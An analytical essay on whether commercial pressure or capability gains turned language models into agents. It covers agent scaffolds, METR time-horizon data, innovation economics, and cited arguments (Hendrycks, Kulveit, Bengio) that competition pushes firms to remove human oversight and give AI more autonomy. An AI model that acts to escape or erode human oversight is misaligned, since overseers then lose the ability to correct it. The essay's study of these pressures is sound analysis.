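# Did commercial incentives or capability gains turn predictive AI models into agents?

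## What changed when predictive models began to act

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, only returned text, and the person using it decided what to do next. A model that only returns an output is a predictive model. By 2026, companies were selling agents built on the same kind of model. An agent pursues a user's goal over several steps. It chooses actions, such as running a command or a search, reads the results and adjusts, continuing until it finishes the job or gets stuck.

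One common explanation of the change is commercial pressure. Companies expected revenue from agents, investors funded the attempt, and each company feared that a rival would get there first. The other is capability gain, an increase in what the models could do, regardless of why anyone sought or paid for it. The two explanations are compatible, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words to ask different questions. This section begins with the machinery, which changed less than one might expect.

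### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, developers run the model on enormous amounts of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the actual token xₜ. To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop is closed because every token added after the user's prompt comes from the model itself. If the model writes that a piece of code works, nothing in the process tests the code.

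Learning to predict text takes a model some way towards agency, because human text is full of people pursuing goals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern writes that he considered the idea of a planner hidden inside a purely predictive system mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on text, could imitate agents. GPT-3 could describe the next step in a character's plan, but it had no way to carry out that step.

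### The agent loop

A predictive model acts through a scaffold (engineers also call it a harness), the ordinary software around the model that runs the actions it chooses and feeds the results back to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow it through a small task.

Suppose an online shop's software fails a test. The test checks that 10 percent off a price of 50 gives 45, but the software returns 40. The user types a request to make the test pass.

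1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer (a shell for running commands, for instance), the folder in which the work takes place, and the user's goal.
2. The model produces a continuation. Instead of an answer it is a tool call, a short structured text that names the shell tool and the command that runs the tests.
3. The scaffold recognises the tool call and runs the command. The model executes nothing itself.
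4. The scaffold appends the result, "expected 45, got 40", to the prompt and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model now predicts from a longer text, one that includes the error. Its next output asks for the file with the discount function. The function turns out to be correct, but it looks up the type of discount in a settings file, so the following output asks for that file. The file says "amount" where it should say "percent". The model outputs an edit, then another call to run the tests.

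The tests pass, and the scaffold returns that result to the model as well. The model then outputs a message to the user with no tool call, which ends the loop. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence for a request to fix a login bug: Codex reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a formatting error, and runs them once more.

The agent differs from a text generator at step 4, where the tokens in the test result come from outside the model and can contradict its prediction. Each request in Codex is self-contained, so the agent's only memory between steps is the prompt, which keeps growing. Resending it makes agents expensive to run. If every step adds k tokens, n steps send k·n(n+1)/2 tokens in total, which is 55·k for ten steps and 5,050·k for a hundred. Bolin concedes that the data sent grows quadratically, but explains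 that reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt keeps the computation needed to run the model roughly linear. The prompt also has a maximum length, the context window, so Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it gets too long.

The scaffold is simple. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, and notes that developers can write many of the common patterns in a few lines of code. A competent programmer could have written such a loop around GPT-3 in 2020, so its invention cannot explain why agents became ordinary products only years later. Either the models were not good enough, or nobody had enough reason to pay to improve them.

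### Four ways to repair the same test

Plenty of products put a model near a tool without being agents, and the failing test shows where they differ.

In the first case, the user pastes the discount function and the error into a chat window, and the model returns a rewritten function. The user copies it into the program, runs the test and, if it still fails, pastes in the new error. The model has no access to the settings file unless the user pastes that in too. The user is doing the scaffold's work. This is tool AI, which informs or advises while a human decides and acts.

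A company could automate the copying with a fixed workflow. A script runs the tests, sends the failing function and its error to a model, inserts the reply, runs the tests again and emails the outcome to a programmer. The script's author chose every step in advance. Because the script sends only the function, the workflow will fail on this bug however often it runs. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

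A chatbot that makes one search is closer to the border between chatbots and agents. The user asks why a discount might come out too large, the model outputs a search query, the scaffold runs it, and the model writes an answer from the results. The search is an action with a result, so it counts as one turn of the loop. But the chatbot changes nothing in the shop's software and gets no feedback on whether its advice worked. If it made twenty searches, choosing each based on the last, it would be a research agent, so the difference here is one of degree.

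The agent finds the settings file because nobody fixed its steps beforehand. That freedom makes it cost more to run, and Anthropic warns that errors can compound from step to step. In its guide at the end of 2024, Anthropic advised developers to use the simplest design that works, which for many applications meant a single well-prepared call to a model.

Sellers have not kept to these distinctions. The Decoder's 2026 newsletter *Frontier Radar #1* criticizes Microsoft for spending months calling glorified prompt templates "agents". In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on Anthropic's guide of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison objected that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. This inconsistent usage also affects any count of "agents" sold or adopted.

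### Tools, agents and Google Maps

The contrast between advising and acting predates language models. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it central to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), his critique of a charity concerned with dangerous AI. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user does the driving, and can change the settings or ignore the route if they dislike it.

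Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two pairs of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent executes A. Programmers can choose which to build wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky thought they could do so in most or all modern software. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

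Karnofsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, though some later accounts say 2013. He had already used the example in an email of 15 May 2011 to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Their correspondence is public as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Ten days later, Tallinn raised both of today's explanations in a single email. He asked whether it would not be "rather trivial" to turn such a predictor into an actor by adding a main loop that uses it to maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also asked whether groups with competing systems would come under pressure to cut the time that a system spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this very relevant.

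The scaffold in the steps above is close to Tallinn's main loop, except that its goal is a sentence in the prompt rather than an explicit quantity to maximise. Karnofsky's separation of tools from agents also holds in one respect, since the same model is a tool in a chat window and an agent inside Codex, and it becomes an adviser again if it loses permission to run commands. But whether a model is a tool or an agent no longer depends only on the last instruction, because developers now train models to act. They do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward.

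"Goal-directed" here describes behaviour. The agent tries another command when one fails and stops when the tests pass. An observer can check both without examining the system's internals, and neither implies that anything inside it wants the tests to pass. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe a tool program as "wanting" something. Whether "wanting" could ever accurately describe an agent is a separate question, and companies' reasons for building agents do not depend on the answer.

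### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2026

| Date | Release | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Continues a text on almost any subject |
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot (preview) | Suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answers in conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, ChatGPT plugins, AutoGPT | Calls outside services; AutoGPT, an open-source experiment, runs GPT-4 in a loop |
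| September 2024 | o1 (preview) | Reasons at length before answering |
| October 2024 | Computer use for Claude (beta) | Clicks and types on a screen |
| January–February 2025 | Operator, Deep Research, Claude Code (preview) | Operates websites, researches reports, edits and runs code |
| April 2025 | o3, Codex CLI | Uses tools in the middle of its reasoning; works on code on the user's own machine |
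| November–December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | General models with planning and tool use trained in |

By January 2026, Codex was a suite of agents for the command line, the cloud and the code editor. The Decoder's editors argue that the shift came without a single breakthrough product like ChatGPT. Commentators had declared 2025 the year of the agent and by December were calling it a flop, but the models people already used had changed in the meantime. The newsletter's example is o3, which analyses a picture by searching the web, writing code to zoom in and searching again before answering, without a human laying out the steps.

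Release dates are a rough guide, because a company may ship a product well after it first worked in the laboratory or well before it works reliably. Still, an explanation has to account for the cluster of releases from late 2024 to the end of 2025.

### What it means to say that something "drove" the change

The claim that revenue or capability drove the change can mean that the change would not have happened without that factor. It can also mean that the factor determined when the change happened (2025 rather than 2021 or 2035), or which kind of agent appeared and for which work.

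Economists have argued over the same ambiguity since the 1960s, using the terms technology push and demand pull. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) defines technology push as technical breakthroughs making new products possible, and demand pull as inventors directing their research towards what they think the market will buy. Commercial pressure is somewhat broader than demand pull, since fear of a rival can lead a company to act before any customer has asked for anything.

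It is too easy to argue that either capability gains or commercial incentives were necessary for predictive models to become agents. In *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, Chidamber and Kon (1993) reviewed the main studies on both sides and cite a remark from one of them that manufacturing could not exist without electricity, so technology push is in some sense always present. The same could be said of demand, since somebody always has to pay. They also report that the economists Mowery and Rosenberg accused the demand-pull studies of confusing human wants, which are endless, with market demand, and would accept only a demonstrable shift in what buyers will purchase as evidence. People have long wanted machines to do their work for them, so that want cannot explain a change in 2025.

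The best evidence for the influence of demand concerns the direction of invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler found that the more an industry invested, the more patents appeared for equipment that it could use. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer 1982) reports that investment explained 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents in Schmookler's samples, but only about half as much when he sorted patents by the industry that made the invention rather than the one that would use it. On this reading, demand largely determines what inventions are for, while existing knowledge has more influence on where they originate. Scherer's own test, on the patents of 443 large American corporations, found a weaker link between investment and equipment patents, at 54 percent. He also found that patents matched investment from about the time of the inventions more closely than investment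 from earlier years, which may be chance or may mean that companies anticipate demand. If they do, expected revenue may have influenced a product's development even though the revenue itself came later.

Demand looks weaker as an explanation of when inventions appear. Nathan Rosenberg's *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) answered Schmookler that the sciences develop unevenly, so inventions are not equally possible in every field, however large the market. In a study of wind power, *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, Nemet (2009) found that filings of the most important patents fell steeply just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market. Hötte, using data on 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, found support for technology push as a driver of growth and innovation, but none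 for demand pull. None of these studies concerns software, and patents are a crude measure of invention, so the studies show what can happen but do not establish what happened with agents.

Capability gains and commercial incentives can shape different aspects of the same technology. With high-fructose corn syrup, research mostly determined when the product could be made, while the market mostly determined what it was used for. Chidamber and Kon summarise a case history that followed the sweetener through scientific journals and industry records from 1932 to 1972. It originated in medical research on cell metabolism that no soft-drink maker had commissioned. It became a cheaper domestic substitute for sugar because industrial sugar buyers were willing to pay for one.

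Agents could have followed that pattern, with models becoming reliable enough for long tasks around 2024 and paying customers then steering them towards software and office work. The reverse is equally possible. A rush of investment could have set the date, while the direction came from a technical fact, that code comes with tests a program can use to check an agent's work easily. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether models' time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that they complete at a stated success rate) rose before or after companies committed money to agents. The answer may also depend on where the history begins. Chidamber and Kon found that studies of single firms and projects tend to credit the market, while the corn-syrup history, which covered more than forty years, credited science. Similarly, an account of agents that begins with the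 product launches of 2025 will tend to emphasize customers, while one that begins with GPT-3 will tend to emphasize research.

Commercial incentives can themselves cause capability gains, so the order of events alone may not show which one turned models into agents. If a company raised money on the promise of agents and spent it on training models to use tools, the models improved before the products appeared, but investors paid for that improvement because they expected demand for agents.

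## The case that commercial pressure drove the change

According to the commercial explanation, people who pay for software want work done, and they accept advice on how to do it only as a substitute. If a person has to approve every step, the software can save only so much time and money. A firm that removes this limit can offer more for less and win customers, so its rivals have to do the same or lose business. If this is true, agents would have displaced tools even if most AI developers had preferred tools.

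The claims about buyers and approval are fairly easy to defend. The claims about competition need evidence of how firms actually behaved, and there is much less of that.

### Buyers want the work done

Gwern made the economic argument in 2016, years before anyone sold a chatbot built on a large language model. Using Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps against him, he argued that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to have directions for their own sake. Similarly, they would rather have the profit from a trade than a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds. He therefore expected people to systematically prefer agents to tools, unless the agents were considerably worse. That condition matters because an agent that gets stuck halfway through a task may be less useful than good advice.

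Gwern also had a commercial precedent. YouTube had replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that it trained by reinforcement learning.

A company selling a tool usually charges for each person who uses it, whereas a company selling an agent can charge for finished work. BestHub's *Generative AI's Act o1*, a summary of an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Sierra, whose customer-support agent is priced per issue. In a 2026 newsletter, Linas reports that investors have come to favour a version of this idea from Julien Bek, a partner at Sequoia. Bek argued that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, so the larger opportunity is the budget for labour. On those figures, a seller that could compete for both budgets would face a market seven times the size of the software market alone. Linas is sceptical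 of how completely investors agree on this, and the ratio doesn't show how much of the market an AI company could win.

The premise is weakest where buyers do not know what they want until they see the options. Someone planning a holiday may look at several routes before choosing where to go, and an agent that booked the first one would skip the comparison they needed to decide.

### What a human in the loop costs

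The argument about approval rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for calculating how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a programmer works with a model in ten-minute cycles. The model takes four minutes to propose a change, and the programmer takes six to read and approve it. A faster model can shorten only the first four minutes, so p is 0.4. An infinitely fast model would cut the cycle to six minutes, making the work 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

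| Model's time | Whole cycle | Speed-up from the faster model | Further speed-up if nobody approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.25 | 4 |
| 24 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 1.56 | 16 |
| Close to zero | 6 minutes | 1.67 | No fixed limit |

The programmer's time also limits how far the cost can fall. If that time costs a dollar a minute, a cycle that takes six minutes of it will cost at least six dollars, however cheap the model becomes.

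Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can never make the system more than twice as fast, which Gwern considers a crippling disadvantage in such a market. He finds the heavy losses at the trading firm Knight Capital unsurprising because no profitable high-frequency trading firm could keep many humans in the loop, which made it hard for anyone to step in before the losses mounted.

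As the last column of the table shows, dropping the approval step makes the work 2.5 times as fast with a slow model and 16 times as fast with a model ten times faster. The commercial reward for removing the human therefore grows as models improve, even if customers want the same things as before.

Amdahl's law is an argument for interrupting the software less often, which doesn't require a company to give up control altogether. If the programmer reviewed ten changes at once, and the review still took six minutes, ten cycles with the original model would take 46 minutes instead of 100. A company can also set limits in advance and let the software act freely within them.

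Gwern thinks that human overseers also become less useful for catching mistakes, a benefit that could otherwise justify the delay they cause. His evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players left most of the playing to the program and picked among its suggestions. By his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

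Chess is a favourable case because the rules are exact and the result is always clear. Gwern's other example, airline pilots, is less convincing. He notes that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that a human pilot makes a flight safer on balance. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet because regulators require it. A step that slows a process or adds errors can survive for a long time if the law protects it.

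### From firms that use AI to firms that build it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from a single buyer to competition between firms. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that hand control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They add that investors have reason to favour businesses that can grow by copying software instead of training people. They think regulation also favours AI, because employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while using AI brings few equivalent costs.

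In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a hypothetical story in which a firm gradually gives an AI more autonomy. People check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, the firm drops the checks to save money. It then assigns vaguer tasks. Instead of describing each advertisement in detail, for example, it might ask the AI for a new campaign based on past successes and give it access to a bank account to run the campaign. Firms and countries that resist this change lose out to competitors that adopt it. Hendrycks wrote the story before companies had much experience with such agents.

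Both accounts are about the firms that use AI. To explain why OpenAI or Anthropic built agents, we also need the claim that these developers compete for those firms' business and lose it if they offer only tools. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this link in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they argue that competition between AI companies, and between countries, is selecting for more agentic and autonomous systems. Developers release systems with different degrees of autonomy, customers and investors reward the more autonomous ones, and other developers copy those or fall behind, so the overall shift can happen without anyone aiming for it.

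To show the scale of the incentive, Bengio and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would have a net present value of around 10 quadrillion dollars. They cite Hendrycks for the claim about selection, so the two papers are closer to one argument than to two independent findings. They think the outcome can still change, and they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They hope to persuade developers and governments to develop it. They think only global coordination can stop the race.

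Grey and Segerie (2025) go further in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attributing the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". They argue that selection pressures favour a system that can "increase customer satisfaction" over one that can only "send this email". Their examples of what people want, photo search and stock-market profits, come from Gwern, so they add little evidence of their own on this point.

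An executive who builds an agent because it will make money has still made a deliberate choice, so it is also misleading to treat incentives and choice as opposites. The word "inexorable" adds the claim that if this executive had refused, someone else would have built much the same thing at much the same time. Testing that claim would require a leading developer that stuck to tools while its rivals sold agents, to see whether it lost customers and funding.

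Economists have not settled how competition shapes agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) calls this an important question that economists have the tools to answer. It also considers agents that work better with others of their own type, which would make the best purchase depend on what everyone else has bought. Buyers could then prefer the most common agent to the most autonomous one.

The more modest claim that commercial incentives influenced what AI was built for is easier to defend. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson contend that the industry's incentives bias AI towards automating work and away from complementing the people who do it. If so, different incentives might have turned the same science into better tools. That fits the older patent research, in which demand influenced what inventions were for more than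 when they became possible.

### How large the prize might be

Before 2025, people who made the economic argument seldom quantified it. For example, *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, an AI Impacts page last edited in July 2024, answers the question in one sentence, saying that AI systems with preferences of their own are likely to be commercially desirable.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, attempted an estimate. He compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive, and output is

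Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α),

where K is capital, L the number of human workers, A the level of technology and α the share of output that goes to capital. In Agent World, AI systems also work on their own, so L becomes L + ωN. N is the number of agents, which rises with spending on computing hardware, and ω is the number of human workers that each agent is worth. The same difference applies to research. AI tools help human researchers to have more ideas, whereas agents are additional researchers. Growth in Tool World therefore depends on a human population that grows by little more than half a percent a year, while Agent World can manufacture workers.

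Many of the quantities are guesses. Sytsma let ω vary from 1 to 10, for instance, and the share of national output spent on computing hardware from 0.3 to 10 percent. He ran the model 1,000 times with random combinations of values.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of the economy in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

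On average, Agent World's economy ends up 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth account for much of that figure. Compounding the two median growth rates over twenty years makes Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large. In around 2 percent of runs, Tool World's economy ends up slightly larger because the agents need too much computing power and are little better than people.

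Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by the size of its population. He also assumed that agents are safe, at least as productive as an average worker and able to replace one perfectly. The coding agents of 2025 fell far short of these assumptions, so his result is better read as an upper bound on what agents could eventually be worth than as an estimate of what they were worth to the companies that launched them.

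The gains in the model are also an imperfect measure of commercial pressure because they go to the whole economy, while a developer would keep only what it could charge for. The model has a single economy without competitors, so it leaves out the fear of losing to a rival. It does estimate the value of moving faster, which is the closest it comes to the pressure of a race. If agents can start to multiply themselves one year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 percent of a year's national output in the median case, with a range from 20 to 380 percent.

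Sytsma also calculated that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers the lower figure a low bar if the danger is human extinction. But an AI company cannot charge for preventing a catastrophe, so a society could prefer tools while each of its companies had good reason to sell agents.

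### What OpenAI and its investors expected

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company wanted. OpenAI's "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy" became public, heavily redacted, in the United States government's antitrust case against Google. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* dates the document to late 2024, before OpenAI released either o3 or Operator, its first agent for using websites.

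OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" during the first half of 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, the assistant would handle tasks and take action on users' behalf. Laptop Mag (2025) quotes the financial reasoning, which was that the assistant would "generate enough monetizable demand to pursue these new models" in the second half of the year. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* takes this to mean that OpenAI would turn to generating demand in the second half. The full sentence in Laptop Mag more naturally means that the assistant would bring in the demand that would justify the next models. On that reading, OpenAI saw an assistant that acts as a way to pay for expensive research. The document describing the plan also discusses rival products, including Claude and Gemini, and how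 OpenAI planned to beat them.

This is a very direct statement of commercial motive, but the same document gives another reason for the date. BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the timing was right because its models were "finally smart enough to reliably perform agentic tasks". A strategy paper is meant to persuade colleagues, so it may exaggerate how ready the models were. It still shows that OpenAI's planners did not think demand alone made 2025 the right year.

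Investors reasoned similarly. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1*, an essay from autumn 2024, observed that only companies with access to vast sums of capital were still competing to build the largest models. It said this consolidation set the stage for a race in reasoning and agentic capabilities, and asked where investors would find the best returns. But the essay began with the research, saying that models had started to reason at length before answering and that this was "unlocking" agentic applications.

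Critics of the industry also see a commercial motive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that warns against building superhuman AI, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

OpenAI's plan and Sequoia's essay both date from the last months of 2024, around or after the preview of o1. They are good evidence that the people who built and funded the agents of 2025 expected to make money from them. Showing that people funded the research behind o1 for the same reason would take evidence from earlier years.

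### An old wish and a recent change

Gwern wrote that regulation or fear of disaster might slow agents down, "but the pressure will always be there". Constant pressure does not meet Mowery and Rosenberg's requirement of a demonstrable shift in what buyers will purchase.

Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that the pressure grew. The table of approval times shows one way this happens, since the human's six minutes hold up more work when the model is faster and better. But this reply concedes much of the argument to capability gains. If companies had more to gain from agents because models had improved, then the improvement determined when the change happened, and commercial pressure led companies to use it in products.

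A stronger reply is that each generation of models was more expensive to train, so companies needed more revenue to pay for the next one, whether or not agents were ready. That would explain why OpenAI tied its assistant to the funding of later models, and why a company would launch agents too early. It does not explain why the agents worked, except through the research that the money funded.

In its later essay *2026*, subtitled "This is AGI", Sequoia Capital attributes the arrival of agents that can work for long periods to Claude Code and other coding agents "crossing a capability threshold" within the preceding few weeks. This account is more telling because Sequoia, as an investor, has an obvious interest in describing AI as a market. Buyers' wishes had not changed in those weeks. On this evidence, commercial pressure explains the direction and urgency of the work better than it explains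 when the agents arrived.

### Where mistakes are expensive

Buyers have good reason to keep paying a reviewer to approve a model's actions in markets where mistakes are expensive. Suppose a review costs six dollars, the model makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of its actions, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those mistakes. Each review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 mistakes, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs more than 6/0.016, or 375 dollars. A wrong discount in an online shop may cost less than that, but a wrong dose of a drug can cost far more.

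If the model improves enough to make serious mistakes in only 0.2 percent of actions, the threshold rises to 3,750 dollars, and many more buyers will drop the review. Liability therefore limits the commercial argument but doesn't refute it. It implies that agents should spread first where mistakes are easy to notice and undo, and reach other work as they become more reliable.

The law also affects the calculation, because it determines who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Legal scholars are still debating how to treat agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses Maarten Herbosch's argument that current agents need constant human consultation, which weakens the case for recognising them as "e-persons". As long as a person or company has to answer for what an agent does, they have a reason to keep checking it. This reduces the cost advantage that Kulveit and colleagues see in the light regulation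 of AI, though the size of the effect will differ between, say, a hospital and an advertising agency.

### Rivalry without customers

Armies don't sell products, but they have the same reason as trading firms to remove slow humans from fast processes. Gwern writes that the United States Air Force struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, while operational demands turned human control into a formality. He adds that by 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterward.

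Hendrycks names competition as the driving force, "be it economic or national". Grouping the two makes the commercial explanation too easy to confirm, since almost any race would count in its favour, though it may be fair in a forecast about AI in general. Bengio and colleagues more usefully list profit and national security as separate motives. They also report that private capital now provides the vast majority of investment in AI research and development, so military rivalry is unlikely to have been the main source of money for language-model agents. Still, that rivalry suggests that people might have built some agents even without a market for them.

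Researchers might also have built agents without commercial pressure. *LLMs as a planning overhang* predicts that people will make agents regardless, "because ML researchers love making things". Bengio and colleagues point out that the field spent decades pursuing agency alongside intelligence, with the human mind as its model. Curiosity is enough to explain a prototype, since the agent loop is so simple, but it doesn't explain where the money to train a leading model would come from. The objection is therefore weaker if useful agents needed expensive training rather than little more than the loop.

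## The case that capability gains drove the change

A programmer could have wrapped the agent loop around GPT-3, so anyone who credits capability gains has to explain what the models of 2020 lacked. The usual answer is that they weren't reliable enough. A long task fails unless the model gets almost every step right, and for years models got too many steps wrong. Gwern separately argues that a system that can act also finds better answers, so researchers who wanted only good answers would still have had a reason to build agents.

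### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which half of attempts succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
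| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a hundred-step task from 37 to 90 percent. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times as long. Steady progress in the laboratory can therefore look sudden to a customer who finds an agent hopeless one year and usually successful the next.

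This fits an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help.

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that can notice and repair their mistakes. In the online shop, the failing test printed "expected 45, got 40", so a wrong edit would have shown up at once. If a model gets 99 percent of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the model finishes a hundred-step task about 90 percent of the time. Software often comes with tests that expose mistakes this quickly, but it may take months to discover that a research question was badly chosen.

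A model's mistakes are not independent either. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Many failures must therefore come from something specific that the model cannot do, and making its other steps more reliable would not prevent them.

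### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, not by the number of steps, and then looks for the length at which an agent starts to fail.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions as the agent and know no more about the project than a new freelancer would. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR treats it as a two-hour task. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.

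The agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, the next step is to fit a curve for each model, which one can write as

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that best match the passes and failures. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

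A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work unattended. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually needs much less time than a person.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and retested fourteen models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the new suite.

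| Model | Release | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

Over the whole series, which starts in 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and counting only those since 2024, every 89 days. Over a year, the slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the fastest by 17.

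This series supports the reliability argument quite well. The hobbyists who ran GPT-4 in a loop in 2023 were using a model that completed half of the tasks that take a person three or four minutes. Few people would set up and supervise an agent to save so little time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has likewise called the company's early work on agents premature. When Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, it had just released a model that completed half of the tasks that take a person about an hour.

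### How far to trust the series

The trend has held up better than the individual numbers. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had penalised steep curves. This had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and raised the strongest models' 50 percent horizons. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, so the January figures for the latest models in the table are somewhat too high.

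METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR excluded tasks whose text was public, the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those problems.

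A few tasks can have this much influence because long ones are scarce. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. The shortage already affected the 2025 results, when the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about five. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

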